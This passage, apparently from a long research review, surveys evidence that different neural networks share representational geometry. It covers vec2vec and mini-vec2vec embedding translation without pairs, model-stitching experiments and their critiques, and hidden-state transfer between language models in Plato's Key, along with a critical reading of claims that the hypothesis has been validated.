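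Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, found high agreement without using captions. For each of 1,456 words, they calculated the direction in a model's hidden state that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They compared the arrangement of these directions across 23 language models from five families. Debiased CKA between families averaged 0.50 in the first layer and 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words. The models' output vectors alone gave 0.64, so much of the agreement is already present in those vectors.

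Here too, agreement rose with model size and then levelled off, but the plateau began at about a billion parameters, much earlier than in comparisons with vision. Agreement among text models can evidently be high without continuing to grow as the models improve.

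## Translating text embeddings without paired texts

CKA, mKNN and similar scores compare two models' vectors for the same items, so the experimenter must know which vectors belong together. In 2025, Jha and colleagues introduced vec2vec, a program that learns to translate text embeddings from one model's space into another's without this information, using two sets of vectors that come from different texts. They claim that such translation is possible between models trained on the same kind of data with the same objective, and call this the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

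A successful translation is stronger evidence of shared geometry than a high similarity score. Relative representations require a list of correct pairs, and CKA can be high for unrelated spaces. Vec2vec learns to translate without pairs. Its translation of a new text's vector succeeds if it lies closer to that text's true vector in the other space than to 8,191 others. If the spaces were unrelated, this would happen about once in 8,192 attempts. Conneau and colleagues had already translated words between languages without pairs, but the vocabularies of two languages mostly cover the same things, whereas the two text collections used for vec2vec have no texts in common.

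### How vec2vec works

Each model has an input adapter, a small network that converts its embeddings to a common format. Both models' embeddings then pass through one shared network, the backbone, and an output adapter converts the result to the space of either model. The translation from the first model to the second is

F₁ = B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₁

where A₁ is the first model's input adapter, T is the backbone and B₂ is the second model's output adapter. For each model, Jha and colleagues used a million 64-token passages from Natural Questions, a collection of people's questions with answers from Wikipedia.

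As in Conneau and colleagues' method for words, an adversarial loss trains the translator to fool discriminators, which here operate both in the models' own spaces and in the shared format. A translator could fool them even if it gave every text the vector of some other text.

Two further losses check that no information disappears. A vector that goes into the shared format and back to its own space should come out unchanged, and so should one that makes a round trip through the other model's space:

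‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖²

Even this doesn't prevent mix-ups. If F₁ swaps the vectors for "cat" and "car" and F₂ swaps them back, the round-trip loss is zero.

The last loss keeps the dot products between texts the same after translation:

(xᵢ·xⱼ − F₁(xᵢ)·F₁(xⱼ))²

Swapping "cat" and "car" would now change their similarity to "dog". (The formula printed in the paper compares dot products from two unmatched sets of texts, which is probably a slip in the notation.)

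### What the training assumes

Using a loss on dot products assumes part of the hypothesis, because it steers the search towards rotations, which are the maps that preserve all dot products. But the loss gives no information about which texts match, and if the two clouds of embeddings had different shapes, no rotation would make them overlap.

The method depends heavily on this assumption. For translation from the model GTE to the model GTR, top-1 accuracy (the share of texts whose true counterpart is the closest match) was 0.91, but it fell to 0.00 when Jha and colleagues removed the loss on dot products. It also fell to 0.00 when they removed the round-trip loss or the discriminators in the shared format, or did not carefully tune the training settings.

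Jha and colleagues also kept the best of several training runs for each pair of models. Judging runs by their accuracy requires paired texts, which someone with only two sets of vectors would not have. In a test with 15 runs per pair, 14 reached at least 80% accuracy for two related models, but only 3 did for two unrelated ones. At the unrelated pair's success rate, a 95% chance of at least one success would require 14 runs, and a full run took one to seven days on a graphics processor.

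This makes vec2vec hard to use, but it doesn't undermine the evidence for shared geometry, because even the best of 15 random translations would match almost none of the texts.

### Comparing with no translation

As a baseline, Jha and colleagues compared the two models' raw vectors directly, without translating them. The table gives top-1 accuracy among 8,192 candidates for Natural Questions and for hospital records from the MIMIC dataset. When a cell has two numbers, the first is for translation from the first-named model to the second, and the other is for the reverse.

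| Models | Questions, no translation | Questions, vec2vec | Records, no translation | Records, vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE, Stella | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GTE, E5 | 1.00 | 0.99, 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.54, 0.60 |
| Stella, E5 | 0.99, 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59, 0.86 | 0.51, 0.46 |
| Granite, GTR | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.60, 0.51 |
| Granite, GTE | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.08, 0.09 |
| Granite, Stella | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.14 |
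| Granite, E5 | 0.00 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.12, 0.21 |
| GTR, GTE | 0.00 | 0.93, 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| GTR, Stella | 0.00 | 0.99, 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.27, 0.56 |
| GTR, E5 | 0.00 | 0.84, 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

GTE, Stella and E5 are the three models that build on BERT, so their coordinates were already similar, and nearly every question can be matched between them without translation. Vec2vec's success on these models is therefore no evidence that independently trained models converge. Translating from GTE to E5 made the average rank of the right text slightly worse, from 1.00 to 5.19.

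The real evidence comes from the other seven pairs, where the right text ranked around 4,100th on average without translation, as expected by chance. With vec2vec, accuracy averaged 0.95 over the 14 translation directions.

These seven pairs amount to about three independent comparisons, because the three BERT-based models (GTE, Stella and E5) nearly share coordinates. A good translation from GTR to GTE, for example, almost provides the ones to Stella and E5 as well. GTR builds on the language model T5 and Granite on RoBERTa, so the three comparisons are T5 with BERT, T5 with RoBERTa, and BERT with RoBERTa. A test with Qwen, a much larger model, adds another. Translation between Qwen and GTE had an accuracy of 0.92 in one direction and 0.88 in the other, among 1,024 candidates.

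The paper also reports average cosines of 0.74 to 0.92 between translated vectors and the true ones, but these are much weaker evidence than the accuracies. When translating from GTR to GTE, a standard method for matching two clouds of points had an average cosine of 0.85, close to vec2vec's 0.87, yet it matched practically no texts correctly.

### Where vec2vec failed

Accuracy on the medical records was much lower, but vec2vec still did better than chance. For models with different origins, the correct record's average rank ranged from 18 to 1,414. On tweets, which also differ from Wikipedia, accuracy was at least 0.80 in all but one direction, although there were only 800 candidates.

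The models might arrange medical texts differently, or the translator might have learned a map that works only near its training data. For GTE and E5, the translator clearly caused the problem. Their raw vectors matched 98% of the records, and translating them with vec2vec reduced this to between 54% and 60%. Determining which explanation is right for the other pairs would require fitting a map on paired medical records.

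Vec2vec also had mixed results with CLIP's text encoder. Accuracy was 0.72 from CLIP to Granite and 0.61 from CLIP to Stella, but 0.00 from CLIP to GTE. Since Stella and GTE match each other without translation, the failure with GTE probably comes from training rather than a lack of shared structure.

Even imperfect translation is a privacy risk. Jha and colleagues started with only embeddings and recovered some information about up to 80% of a sample of 50 company emails.

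### Replacing the network with a linear map

A flexible network might bend one space to fit another. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, tested whether a linear map close to a rotation would be enough. The method centres the vectors in each space, scales them to length 1 and sorts them into 20 clusters. It then looks for the pairing of clusters, π, that maximizes

Σ S(i, j) S′(π(i), π(j))

where S and S′ hold the cosines between cluster centres in the two spaces.

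For example, suppose one space has clusters for sport, music and law, with cosines of 0.5 between sport and music, 0.3 between music and law, and 0.1 between sport and law. The other space has clusters P, Q and R, with cosines of 0.5 between P and R, 0.3 between P and Q, and 0.1 between Q and R. The cosines match when P is paired with music, Q with law and R with sport, so we can find this pairing without being told what P, Q and R contain.

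Dar repeats the clustering and pairing 30 times and uses the cluster centres as anchors. Each text gets a relative representation, and the program provisionally pairs it with the average of the 50 most similar texts in the other space. A Procrustes rotation fitted to these pairs gives a first translation. The program then improves it by repeatedly finding new neighbours and refitting the rotation.

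Mini-vec2vec had a top-1 accuracy of at least 0.96 in all 20 translation directions, using 60,000 texts and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. Between GTR and E5, where vec2vec was weakest, mini-vec2vec scored 0.98 and 0.96. Only GTR and GTE needed a change of settings, from 20 clusters to 30. The agreement found with vec2vec therefore doesn't depend on a flexible translator.

### Repeating the test in 2026

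Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues repeated the test in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (October 2026), with the same five text models and 250,000 texts for each side. They reported the average of all runs instead of the best run. Their score is the share of wrong candidates that lie closer to the translation than the right one does, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

Vec2vec's average score over ten directions was 0.41, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and it was at or near chance in five of them. Its three best scores, 0.14 to 0.31, were for the BERT-based models, which need no translation. The overall average is roughly what we would expect from the original success rate, since 12 runs at chance and 3 perfect runs would average 0.40. The smaller training set may also have worsened the results.

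Mini-vec2vec was nearly perfect in nine of the ten translation directions, but some runs from GTR to GTE failed. Schnaus and colleagues' own method, GeoWarP, was nearly perfect in all ten. It matches clusters as mini-vec2vec does, but with a better search for the best pairing, and then alternates between pairing individual vectors and refitting a rotation.

The search depended heavily on its starting point. For GTR and GTE, the sorted similarity lists that Artetxe and colleagues used for words scored 0.50, which is chance level. Matching clusters with Dar's original search scored 0.07 to 0.08 before any refinement, and the better search scored 0.00. As with word vectors, a failed search is weak evidence that two spaces differ.

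The main result of 2025 has therefore held up, although the original program is unreliable. The result has not been tested on two sets of texts about different subjects. Jha, Dar and Schnaus and their colleagues all took both sets from Natural Questions, so the two sets covered the same subjects in about the same proportions. When Søgaard and colleagues trained word vectors on different kinds of text, matching without pairs broke down. The same could happen if one set of embeddings came from legal contracts and the other from recipes.

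### How closely the spaces agree

Translation can be near-perfect even when the two geometries agree only loosely. After mini-vec2vec's final step, the average cosine between a translated vector and the true one was only 0.49 to 0.71. These cosines come from centred vectors, unlike those reported for vec2vec. As with word2vec and FastText, this loose agreement is enough to find the right match.

Schnaus and colleagues measured the agreement between the five text models directly. On average, two models shared 32% of a passage's ten nearest neighbours among 8,192 passages, and their CKA was 0.66. Their embeddings matched on which of two passages was closer to a third 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The spaces are far more alike than expected by chance, but most of a passage's nearest neighbours still differ between models.

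Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, found that the agreement depends on distance. They grouped pairs of texts by how far apart they were in a Mistral embedding model, then correlated the distances within each group with those in an OpenAI model. The correlation was above 0.8 for close pairs in one dataset and near zero for distant pairs. The short-range agreement was much weaker for models without contrastive training, which is consistent with the strong hypothesis being limited to models that share an objective.

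They offer a mathematical reason for the short-range agreement. Contrastive training pulls altered copies of a text together while spreading all vectors out. Let the table G describe how an encoder stretches small differences around one text. To a first approximation, training minimizes

c tr(G) − (λ/2) log det(G)

The first term measures how far apart the copies lie, and the second rewards spreading out. The constant c is the size of the alterations, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The minimum is at G = (λ/2c)I, where I is the identity matrix, so the encoder stretches every direction equally. Two such encoders therefore differ locally only in scale. The argument assumes that the alterations vary a text equally in all directions, which is unlikely to be exactly true of real training data.

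Chen and colleagues conclude that the global arrangement of texts differs between models and that a single map between spaces is unreliable, especially when the two collections only partly overlap. Their method starts from 15 to 30 known pairs.

This can be consistent with the success of mini-vec2vec, which relies on similarities between distant clusters. Distances within one group vary little, which lowers the correlation even when two spaces are broadly similar. Each cluster centre in mini-vec2vec also averages more than a thousand texts, so differences in how the models embed individual texts largely cancel out. The models can therefore represent the relationships between broad subjects similarly even if they differ on the exact distance between two unrelated passages.

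### Identifying a match without pairs

Two spaces can have the same geometry and still be impossible to match without paired texts. If four items form a perfect square in both spaces, eight different pairings fit equally well. Shi and colleagues note that success depends on both how similar the spaces are and whether each space alone contains enough information to identify the correspondence.

Schnaus and colleagues found such a case in biology when matching two kinds of measurement taken from the same cells. CKA was high (0.86) and the four cell types formed separate groups in both spaces, but the program matched two of the types to each other. They also point out that there is no reliable way to tell from unpaired data whether two spaces are similar enough to align.

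With three or more spaces, consistency between translations provides a partial check. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, used mini-vec2vec to translate between the brain scans of eight people who had looked at different photographs. For each pair of people, they computed ten candidate rotations and chose among them without using any matched images. Translating from person A to B and then to C should give the same result as translating directly from A to C, so they kept the rotations that came closest to meeting this condition.

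On 515 photographs that all eight people had seen, the closest match was correct 78% of the time, compared with 88% for a rotation fitted on known pairs. The same check could help choose between runs for text models, though a set of translations can be consistent and still wrong.

### From text to images

GeoWarP also found some correspondence between text and image models without pairs. Schnaus and colleagues tested 21 combinations of models on COCO, with images from one half of the dataset and captions from the other. GeoWarP's average score was 0.154, compared with 0.223 for mini-vec2vec and roughly 0.5 for vec2vec. The images and captions don't have to come from the same dataset, since GeoWarP scored 0.236 with captions from a different one.

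A score of 0.154 means that, on average, about 6,200 of the 40,504 test pictures ranked ahead of the right one, which is well short of a usable translation. Between text models, the right passage usually came first. CLIP, which learned from pairs, scored 0.0006. The alignment still carried over broad categories. Without any labelled examples, it assigned 47% of CIFAR-10 photographs to the correct class out of ten.

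*From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) tries to make this kind of alignment more reliable by combining several image models into one space and several text models into another, then fitting a single map between the two. The method needs no pairs of pictures and captions, but all the image models must process the same pictures and all the text models the same texts.

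## Using one model's internal states in another

A similarity score such as CKA or mKNN measures how similarly two sets of vectors are arranged, but not whether the differences matter to the networks that use them. Two spaces might match in almost every direction except one that a later layer depends on, or they might score poorly because of directions that no later layer uses. Stitching tests whether the differences matter by feeding one network's vectors into another and measuring how well the second network still works.

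Bansal and colleagues point out that stitching results come in meaningful units. A drop of three percentage points in accuracy is easy to interpret, while the difference between a CKA of 0.9 and one of 0.8 is hard to interpret. Stitching can also show that model A's vectors work in model B while B's fail in A, whereas CKA is the same whichever model comes first.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, the family of similarity scores that includes CKA, can be used to bound the error after stitching between two kinds of data. High alignment is therefore a reason to expect stitching to work, but successful stitching is much weaker evidence that the representations are similar.

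### Stitching with a trained layer

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014) to test whether different image networks capture the same information. Some early layers from a network trained on photographs of places worked in AlexNet, which was trained to recognize objects, when a small trained layer connected the two.

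Bansal and colleagues turned this into a measurement. Let r be the early layers of one network, A₍>ℓ₎ the layers of network A that come after layer ℓ, and s the connecting layer. Then

stitching penalty = min over s of error(A₍>ℓ₎ ∘ s ∘ r) − error(A)

Training changes only the connecting layer, s, and leaves both networks' weights fixed. This layer has to be simple, usually linear, because a powerful one could solve the task by itself. To check for this, Bansal and colleagues stitched in a network with random weights. The penalty was high, especially at later layers.

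Replacing a trained network's early layers with those of a network that differed only in its random starting weights lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most three percentage points. The drop was at most five points between networks trained on labelled images and networks trained without labels, even though the CKA between such networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. Early layers from networks that were wider, or had trained for longer or on more data, improved the weaker networks that received them. Bansal and colleagues took this as evidence that better networks learn better versions of the same representation.

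### Stitching without training

Relative representations describe each item by its similarities to a fixed list of anchors, which removes the need for a trained layer to connect two models. Moschella and colleagues trained a classifier on relative representations from one encoder, then applied it to those from another, with only the matched anchors linking the two encoders.

The experiment used Amazon reviews and four versions of the language model RoBERTa, each trained on a different language. A classifier learned to tell good reviews from bad ones using the English encoder, then was tested on Spanish, French and Japanese reviews encoded by the models for those languages. The anchors were either reviews paired with their machine translations or matching sentences from Wikipedia. The table gives F1 scores, which account for both false alarms and missed cases. A perfect score is 100, and guessing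 between two classes gives about 50.

| Encoder | Raw coordinates | Relative, review anchors | Relative, Wikipedia anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (not stitched) | 91.5 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 | 78.5 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 |

With raw coordinates, the English classifier did no better than guessing. With relative representations, it lost about seven points on Spanish but 24 on Japanese. Word vectors also matched less well between distant languages.

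The next table gives results for English text, averaged over combinations of four encoders: two versions of BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa.

| Task | Not stitched | Stitched, relative | Stitched, raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (type of question) | 88.1 | 75.9 | 21.5 |
| DBpedia (topic) | 97.4 | 80.5 | 7.0 |
| Amazon (good or bad) | 85.1 | 72.4 | 49.6 |
| Amazon (star rating) | 48.9 | 33.2 | 19.0 |

The DBpedia scores vary widely around their average, with a standard deviation of 21 points. On Amazon reviews, stitching kept 85% of the original score when the classifier separated good reviews from bad, and 68% when it predicted the exact rating.

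Image encoders show the same loss of detail more clearly. On CIFAR-100 images sorted into 20 broad classes, a classifier built on one vision transformer scored 91.9 with its own encoder and between 76.8 and 84.3 with three others. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the scores were 78.9 with its own encoder and between 30.8 and 48.3 with the others. This fits the finding by Koepke and colleagues that text and image models agree better on broad categories than on fine differences, although all the encoders here process images.

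In their stitching experiments, Moschella and colleagues trained new classifiers on relative representations from the start. The classifiers' success shows that two encoders place texts similarly in relation to the anchors, but it doesn't show that the later layers of an existing language model can use another model's hidden states, which readers might assume from the word "stitching".

### Stitches between models that learned different things

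Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, argue that stitching two models together can work well even when their representations contain quite different information. They put handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds and trained one network to recognize the digit while ignoring the colour, and another to recognize the colour while ignoring the digit. They then trained a stitch from the colour network to the digit network on pictures in which each digit always had the same colour. At every layer they tried, the colour network's vectors worked in the digit network at least as well as the digit network's own.

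The colour network might still have carried some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a network on plain coloured squares and stitched it into a network trained on grey digits, using only the squares to train and test the stitch. Accuracy was 100%, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task. The stitch had learned to send red squares to the place for one digit and green squares to the place for another.

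The researchers also replaced the first network with random noise, which they made by picking ten random vectors, one for each class, and scattering thousands of points around each. The noise worked in the digit network and in all but the two earliest layers of a network trained on ImageNet. In another test, vectors from an ImageNet network reached 88% accuracy in the last layer of a network trained to recognize birdsong. The birdsong network scored 78% on its own task.

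This is probably because all these representations form well-separated clusters. A linear map can usually send the centres of ten clusters to any ten other points. Kornblith and colleagues gave much the same reason for rejecting measures that are unaffected by linear maps. When Smith and colleagues spread the noise out so that the clusters overlapped, the stitches became less accurate.

Smith and colleagues also cast doubt on the evidence that stitching identifies better representations. The colour network's vectors improved the digit network, but at some layers the digit network's vectors also improved the colour network. If an improvement meant that the added representation was better, each representation would have to be better than the other.

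They reject the idea that convergence on a shared model of reality explains these stitches, since random noise has no model of reality. They don't claim that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is false, and they note that Huh and colleagues relied mainly on similarity scores. A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because the representations may differ or training may not have found a good map.

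### Stricter ways to stitch

Part of the problem is how researchers train the connecting layer. Smith and colleagues trained it to produce correct answers, which lets it use any route to those answers. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared this with direct matching, which fits the map to reproduce the second network's own vectors:

min over T of average ‖T f(x) − g(x)‖

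Here f(x) and g(x) are the two networks' vectors for the same input x. The answers play no part in the fit.

Balogh and Jelasity checked whether each method rated a layer as most similar to itself, as any sensible measure should. Stitches trained on the answers passed for only 64% of layers in one kind of image network and 24% in another, while direct matching always passed. They attribute the failures to stitches that produce vectors unlike any the second network normally makes but that still happen to trigger the right answer.

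Direct matching doesn't fully answer the objection. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) trained one network on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and another on pictures with a coloured pixel that revealed the class. In deep layers, the second network's vectors seemed compatible with the first network even under direct matching.

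They solve this by checking what each network ignores. For every training picture, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sending network represents it almost exactly as it represents the picture. If that network relies on the coloured pixel, the new image must contain the right pixel but need not contain a recognizable cat. They then fit the connecting layer on these images, using the receiving network's response to each one as the target. A receiving network that detects cats won't respond to these images as it would to a real cat, so the stitch fails on real pictures.

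With this method, agreement between the pixel network and the ordinary one fell to chance. Agreement was higher for a network that differed only in its random start, and it declined as the networks' training became less similar. This is the best reply to Smith and colleagues, because it keeps the advantages of stitching and detects the cases they constructed. But Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and there is no independent measure of how similar two networks really are.

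### Swapping a hidden state between language models

A steering vector is a direction that, when added to a language model's hidden states, makes the model's output express a concept such as happiness. An earlier paper, *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025), reports that a fitted linear map can convert one model's steering vector so that it also influences a different model.

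*Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets a more precise test with a more restricted map. Given the prompt "The capital of Germany is", a language model answers "Berlin". Cheng and colleagues replace its hidden state at "Germany" with a rotated and scaled copy of a second model's hidden state at "France". The transfer succeeds if the first model now answers "Paris". They call the first model the recipient and the second the donor.

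Cheng and colleagues chose this position because language models seem to recall facts in two steps. Early and middle layers build up a representation of the subject at its last token, which Cheng and colleagues call the key, and later layers use it to look up the answer in the model's weights. They swap only the key, so the recipient's later layers still look up the answer.

If z_A is a donor key, its replacement in the recipient is

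ẑ_B = μ_B + sR(z_A − μ_A)

where μ_A and μ_B are the average keys in the two models, R is a rotation and s is a single scale factor. R is the Procrustes rotation. To calculate it, let Z_A and Z_B hold the centred keys for the same facts, one per column. A standard matrix decomposition gives

Z_B Z_Aᵀ = UΣVᵀ, R = UVᵀ

The scale factor is s = ‖Z_B‖ / ‖Z_A‖, which gives the converted keys the same overall spread as the recipient's own. When the two models have different numbers of dimensions, R is the closest equivalent of a rotation. The fit uses fewer than 5,000 facts and no gradient descent, and neither model's weights change.

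The test covered 12 language models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 27 billion parameters, in 20 donor–recipient pairs. The 8,800 facts belonged to 16 relations, such as countries and their capitals or books and their authors. Cheng and colleagues compared each transfer with a self-swap, in which the recipient's own state for "France" replaces its state for "Germany". The table gives the percentage of swaps that produced the donor's answer, for all pairs together and for six individual pairs.

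| Donor and recipient | Rotated donor state | Recipient's own state |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 20 pairs | 41 | 55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral-7B | 34 | 44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-14B to Qwen2.5-1.5B | 38 | 63 |
| Gemma-2-9B to Llama-3.1-8B | 41 | 51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.2-3B | 43 | 46 |
| GLM-4-9B to Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 57 |

The self-swap is the right standard for comparison, since even a model's own state fails to change the answer almost half the time. This may be because later words pick up information about Germany before the swap. A rotated state from another model works about three quarters as well as the model's own. Control maps, including random rotations and rotations fitted on shuffled facts, succeeded at most 2.2% of the time for any pair.

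Models from the same family had little advantage. The median was 43% for the nine pairs within a family and 40% for the 11 pairs across families. The pairs are not independent, though, because ten of the 11 cross-family pairs include Llama-3.1-8B. The test therefore mostly shows that this one model can exchange states with models from seven other families, and all of these models may have been trained on many of the same web pages.

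### What the 41% measures

The choice of facts affects the result. Cheng and colleagues used only facts that both models could already recall. This is reasonable, since a swap can't reveal a shared representation of a fact that one model hasn't learned, but it favours familiar subjects, on which models probably agree most. Bangachev and colleagues found higher agreement on common words than on rare ones.

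Cheng and colleagues also chose the donor and recipient layers that gave the highest accuracy for each pair of networks. Huh and colleagues did the same, but they reported the score on the same items they had used to choose the layers. Cheng and colleagues divided the facts by subject into three groups. They fitted the map on one group, chose the layers on another and measured accuracy on the third, so the choice of layers can't have inflated the result by exploiting chance variation. The 41% still applies only to the most compatible layers in each pair of networks, not to the networks as a whole.

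Finally, fitting the map requires the experimenter to specify which donor key corresponds to which recipient key for thousands of subjects. This makes the task easier than that of vec2vec and mini-vec2vec, which work without pairs. In another respect it is harder, because a network has to be able to use the map's output, while a vec2vec or mini-vec2vec translation only has to be closer to the right vector than to other candidates.

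The design also addresses much of the objection from Smith and colleagues. The fit never uses the recipient's answers, so it can't learn a shortcut to them. A rotation preserves all distances between keys, so it can't move ten clusters to ten arbitrary places. The test subjects were also absent from the fitting data. A map that aligned only broad groups, such as countries and books, could not have distinguished Paris from other capitals. Aligning broad groups would help more with relations in which many subjects share an answer.

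Part of the objection remains, because the recipient only needs to identify which subject the donor state stands for. Two models could place "France" in corresponding positions largely because they have similar representations of the word itself. Hartmann and colleagues had already used a rotation to match nearly all English words between different word-vector programs. A successful swap also doesn't require France to have the same nearest neighbours in both models, since word2vec and FastText could be matched almost perfectly even though they shared only about half of their nearest neighbours.

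### Rotations and more flexible maps

Cheng and colleagues compared their rotation with six other maps. For each of the six, the table shows the number of pairs, out of 20, on which it transferred significantly better or worse than the rotation.

| Map | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, rescaled | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Rotation after whitening | 2 | 13 | 5 |
| Trained neural network | 1 | 8 | 11 |
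| Ridge regression | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Rotation with least-squares scale | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Wasserstein Procrustes | 0 | 4 | 16 |

Ridge regression fits an unrestricted linear map with a penalty on large weights. It did worse than the rotation for 11 pairs, but after rescaling it did worse for only three and better for four. Most of its disadvantage therefore came from the size of the vectors it produced, so the first result doesn't show that stretching the space is harmful.

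The rotation with a least-squares scale shows why size matters. The scale that minimizes the average squared error is

s = c ‖Z_B‖ / ‖Z_A‖

where c is the cosine between the two tables of keys after rotation. If c is 0.6, every converted key lies only 60% as far from the average as it should. This reduces the error, but it also makes each key less distinct, like a cautious guess near the average. The recipient then has a weaker signal for France in particular.

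*LatentPort* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between how accurately a model's memory is reproduced and how useful the result is. It transferred the running memory of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to a nine-billion-parameter one, so the larger model could continue a text without reading it from the start. A trained map reproduced the larger model's memory more accurately than direct copying did, but direct copying still worked unexpectedly well. The two models' coordinates may already have been partly compatible because the models belong to the same family.

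The comparison of maps shows that a rotation is good enough for factual recall, but it doesn't show that the two geometries differ only by a rotation. Between two models with 4,096 dimensions, an unrestricted linear map has about 16.8 million weights, which is a lot to estimate from fewer than 5,000 facts. A rotation has half as many free parameters, about 8.4 million, and it can't amplify noise. It might therefore do as well as or better than the unrestricted map even if the true relationship includes some stretching, as seems to have happened with maps between languages.

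### Chained rotations, fewer dimensions and unrecalled facts

Cheng and colleagues also combined a rotation from model A to model B with one from B to model C, without running the state through B's layers. The combined rotation achieved a median of 99% of the transfer accuracy of a direct rotation from A to C. If A and B shared one set of features, and B and C a different set, the combined rotation should have performed much worse than the direct one. The result suggests that all three models share much of the same structure, at least for the facts used to fit the rotations.

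When the rotation was restricted to each model's top 256 principal components, the directions along which its keys vary most, it kept a median of 74% of the full rotation's accuracy. The restricted rotation has about 33,000 free parameters instead of millions, so the transfer is much harder to attribute to the flexibility of a large map. The result also agrees with Herbst and colleagues' finding that about 100 directions preserved most of the neighbours shared by text and image models. The restricted rotation still lost about a quarter of the accuracy, so directions along which the keys vary less matter too.

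The last experiment involved what Cheng and colleagues call dark memories, facts a model has stored but fails to recall. Replacing the recipient's state for the subject with a rotated donor state recovered 18% of them. Control methods recovered at most 1.1%, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Team Uses Plato's Key to Transfer AI Signals* (2026). Cheng and colleagues conclude that a model can fail to recall a fact because it represents the subject poorly, even though the fact is stored in its weights.

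This conclusion depends on the donor state containing the subject but not the answer. If the donor's state for a book included information about its author, the recipient might get the author's name from that state without having stored that fact itself. The result would still show that one model can use another's state, but not that the recipient had stored the answer.

### Whether this validates the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

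Two days after *Plato's Key* appeared, the AI researcher Trask (2026) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* that neural networks are converging on "the same neurons" and that AI companies are spending billions of dollars on near-copies of one system. Trask suggested that 99.99% of what training produces may already exist in earlier models. If so, Trask argued, companies could save money by transplanting neurons from earlier models, AI progress would slow once the world's supply of new concepts ran out, and the worst fears about self-improving AI would be unfounded. Trask also argued that training could no longer count as creating new insights under copyright law.

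*Plato's Key* supports the narrower claim that language models from different companies represent the subjects of well-known facts similarly enough for one to use another's hidden state after a simple conversion. This is stronger evidence that text models agree than a similarity score alone, because it tests whether the receiving model's own layers can use the converted state.

It doesn't test whether language models agree with image models, because all 12 models are language models. Trask still includes training on images among the changes that supposedly leave the neurons the same.

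The experiment also provides no evidence that agreement grows with ability. In three cases, two sizes of one model family served as donors to the same recipient, and the smaller donor did slightly better each time. For example, Gemma-2-9B scored 41% with Llama-3.1-8B, while Gemma-2-27B scored 35%. The differences are small and the facts varied between pairs, so this isn't evidence of a decline either. The experiment also can't show that models are becoming more accurate about the world, because Cheng and colleagues excluded facts that either model failed to recall.

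The phrase "the same neurons" misdescribes the result, because Cheng and colleagues moved a hidden state, which is a pattern of activity, and not the neurons or weights that produced it. If two networks had the same neurons in a different order, reordering the coordinates would be enough to match their hidden states, whereas a rotation normally mixes all the coordinates together.

The 99.99% figure does not come from the experiment. The closest number is the 99% for chained rotations, which compares two ways of converting a state and does not measure how much two models have in common. Because the test used only facts that both models knew, it couldn't measure how much knowledge is unique to each.

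The argument about cost has the same problem. In the main experiment, the recipient retrieves "Paris" from its own weights, so it must have learned the fact during its own training. On Cheng and colleagues' account, the recipient had also stored the recovered facts. Trask's proposal to replace most training with transplants would require a model to acquire knowledge it lacks from another model's states, and *Plato's Key* does not show that this is possible.

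Trask's claim that the result is encouraging for interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, is better supported. Changing one hidden state at a known word and layer often changes the answer in a predictable way, even when the state comes from another model. But the result concerns simple factual recall, and even a model's own state succeeds only 55% of the time. Trask hopes it will become possible to isolate and remove a dangerous ability, which would require much more reliable control over much less clearly defined knowledge.

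## Comparisons that vary only the seed, the data or the ancestry

The language models that exchanged hidden states in *Plato's Key* came from different companies but were not necessarily independent. Most language models learn from much the same web text, have the same basic design and train on predicting the next token. Some start from the same weights. Two models may therefore agree because they received the same inputs, whether or not those inputs reflect a common world. To separate these causes, researchers have to change one and hold the others fixed.

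### What separately trained models share

*Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) lists the documented training sources of several large models. GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi were all trained on parts of Common Crawl, and GPT, Llama and PaLM were also trained on Wikipedia and books. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) describes a similar overlap among Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo, and calls complete independence of training data "unattainable" at this scale. These lists show that the sources overlap, but not how many documents any two models have in common.

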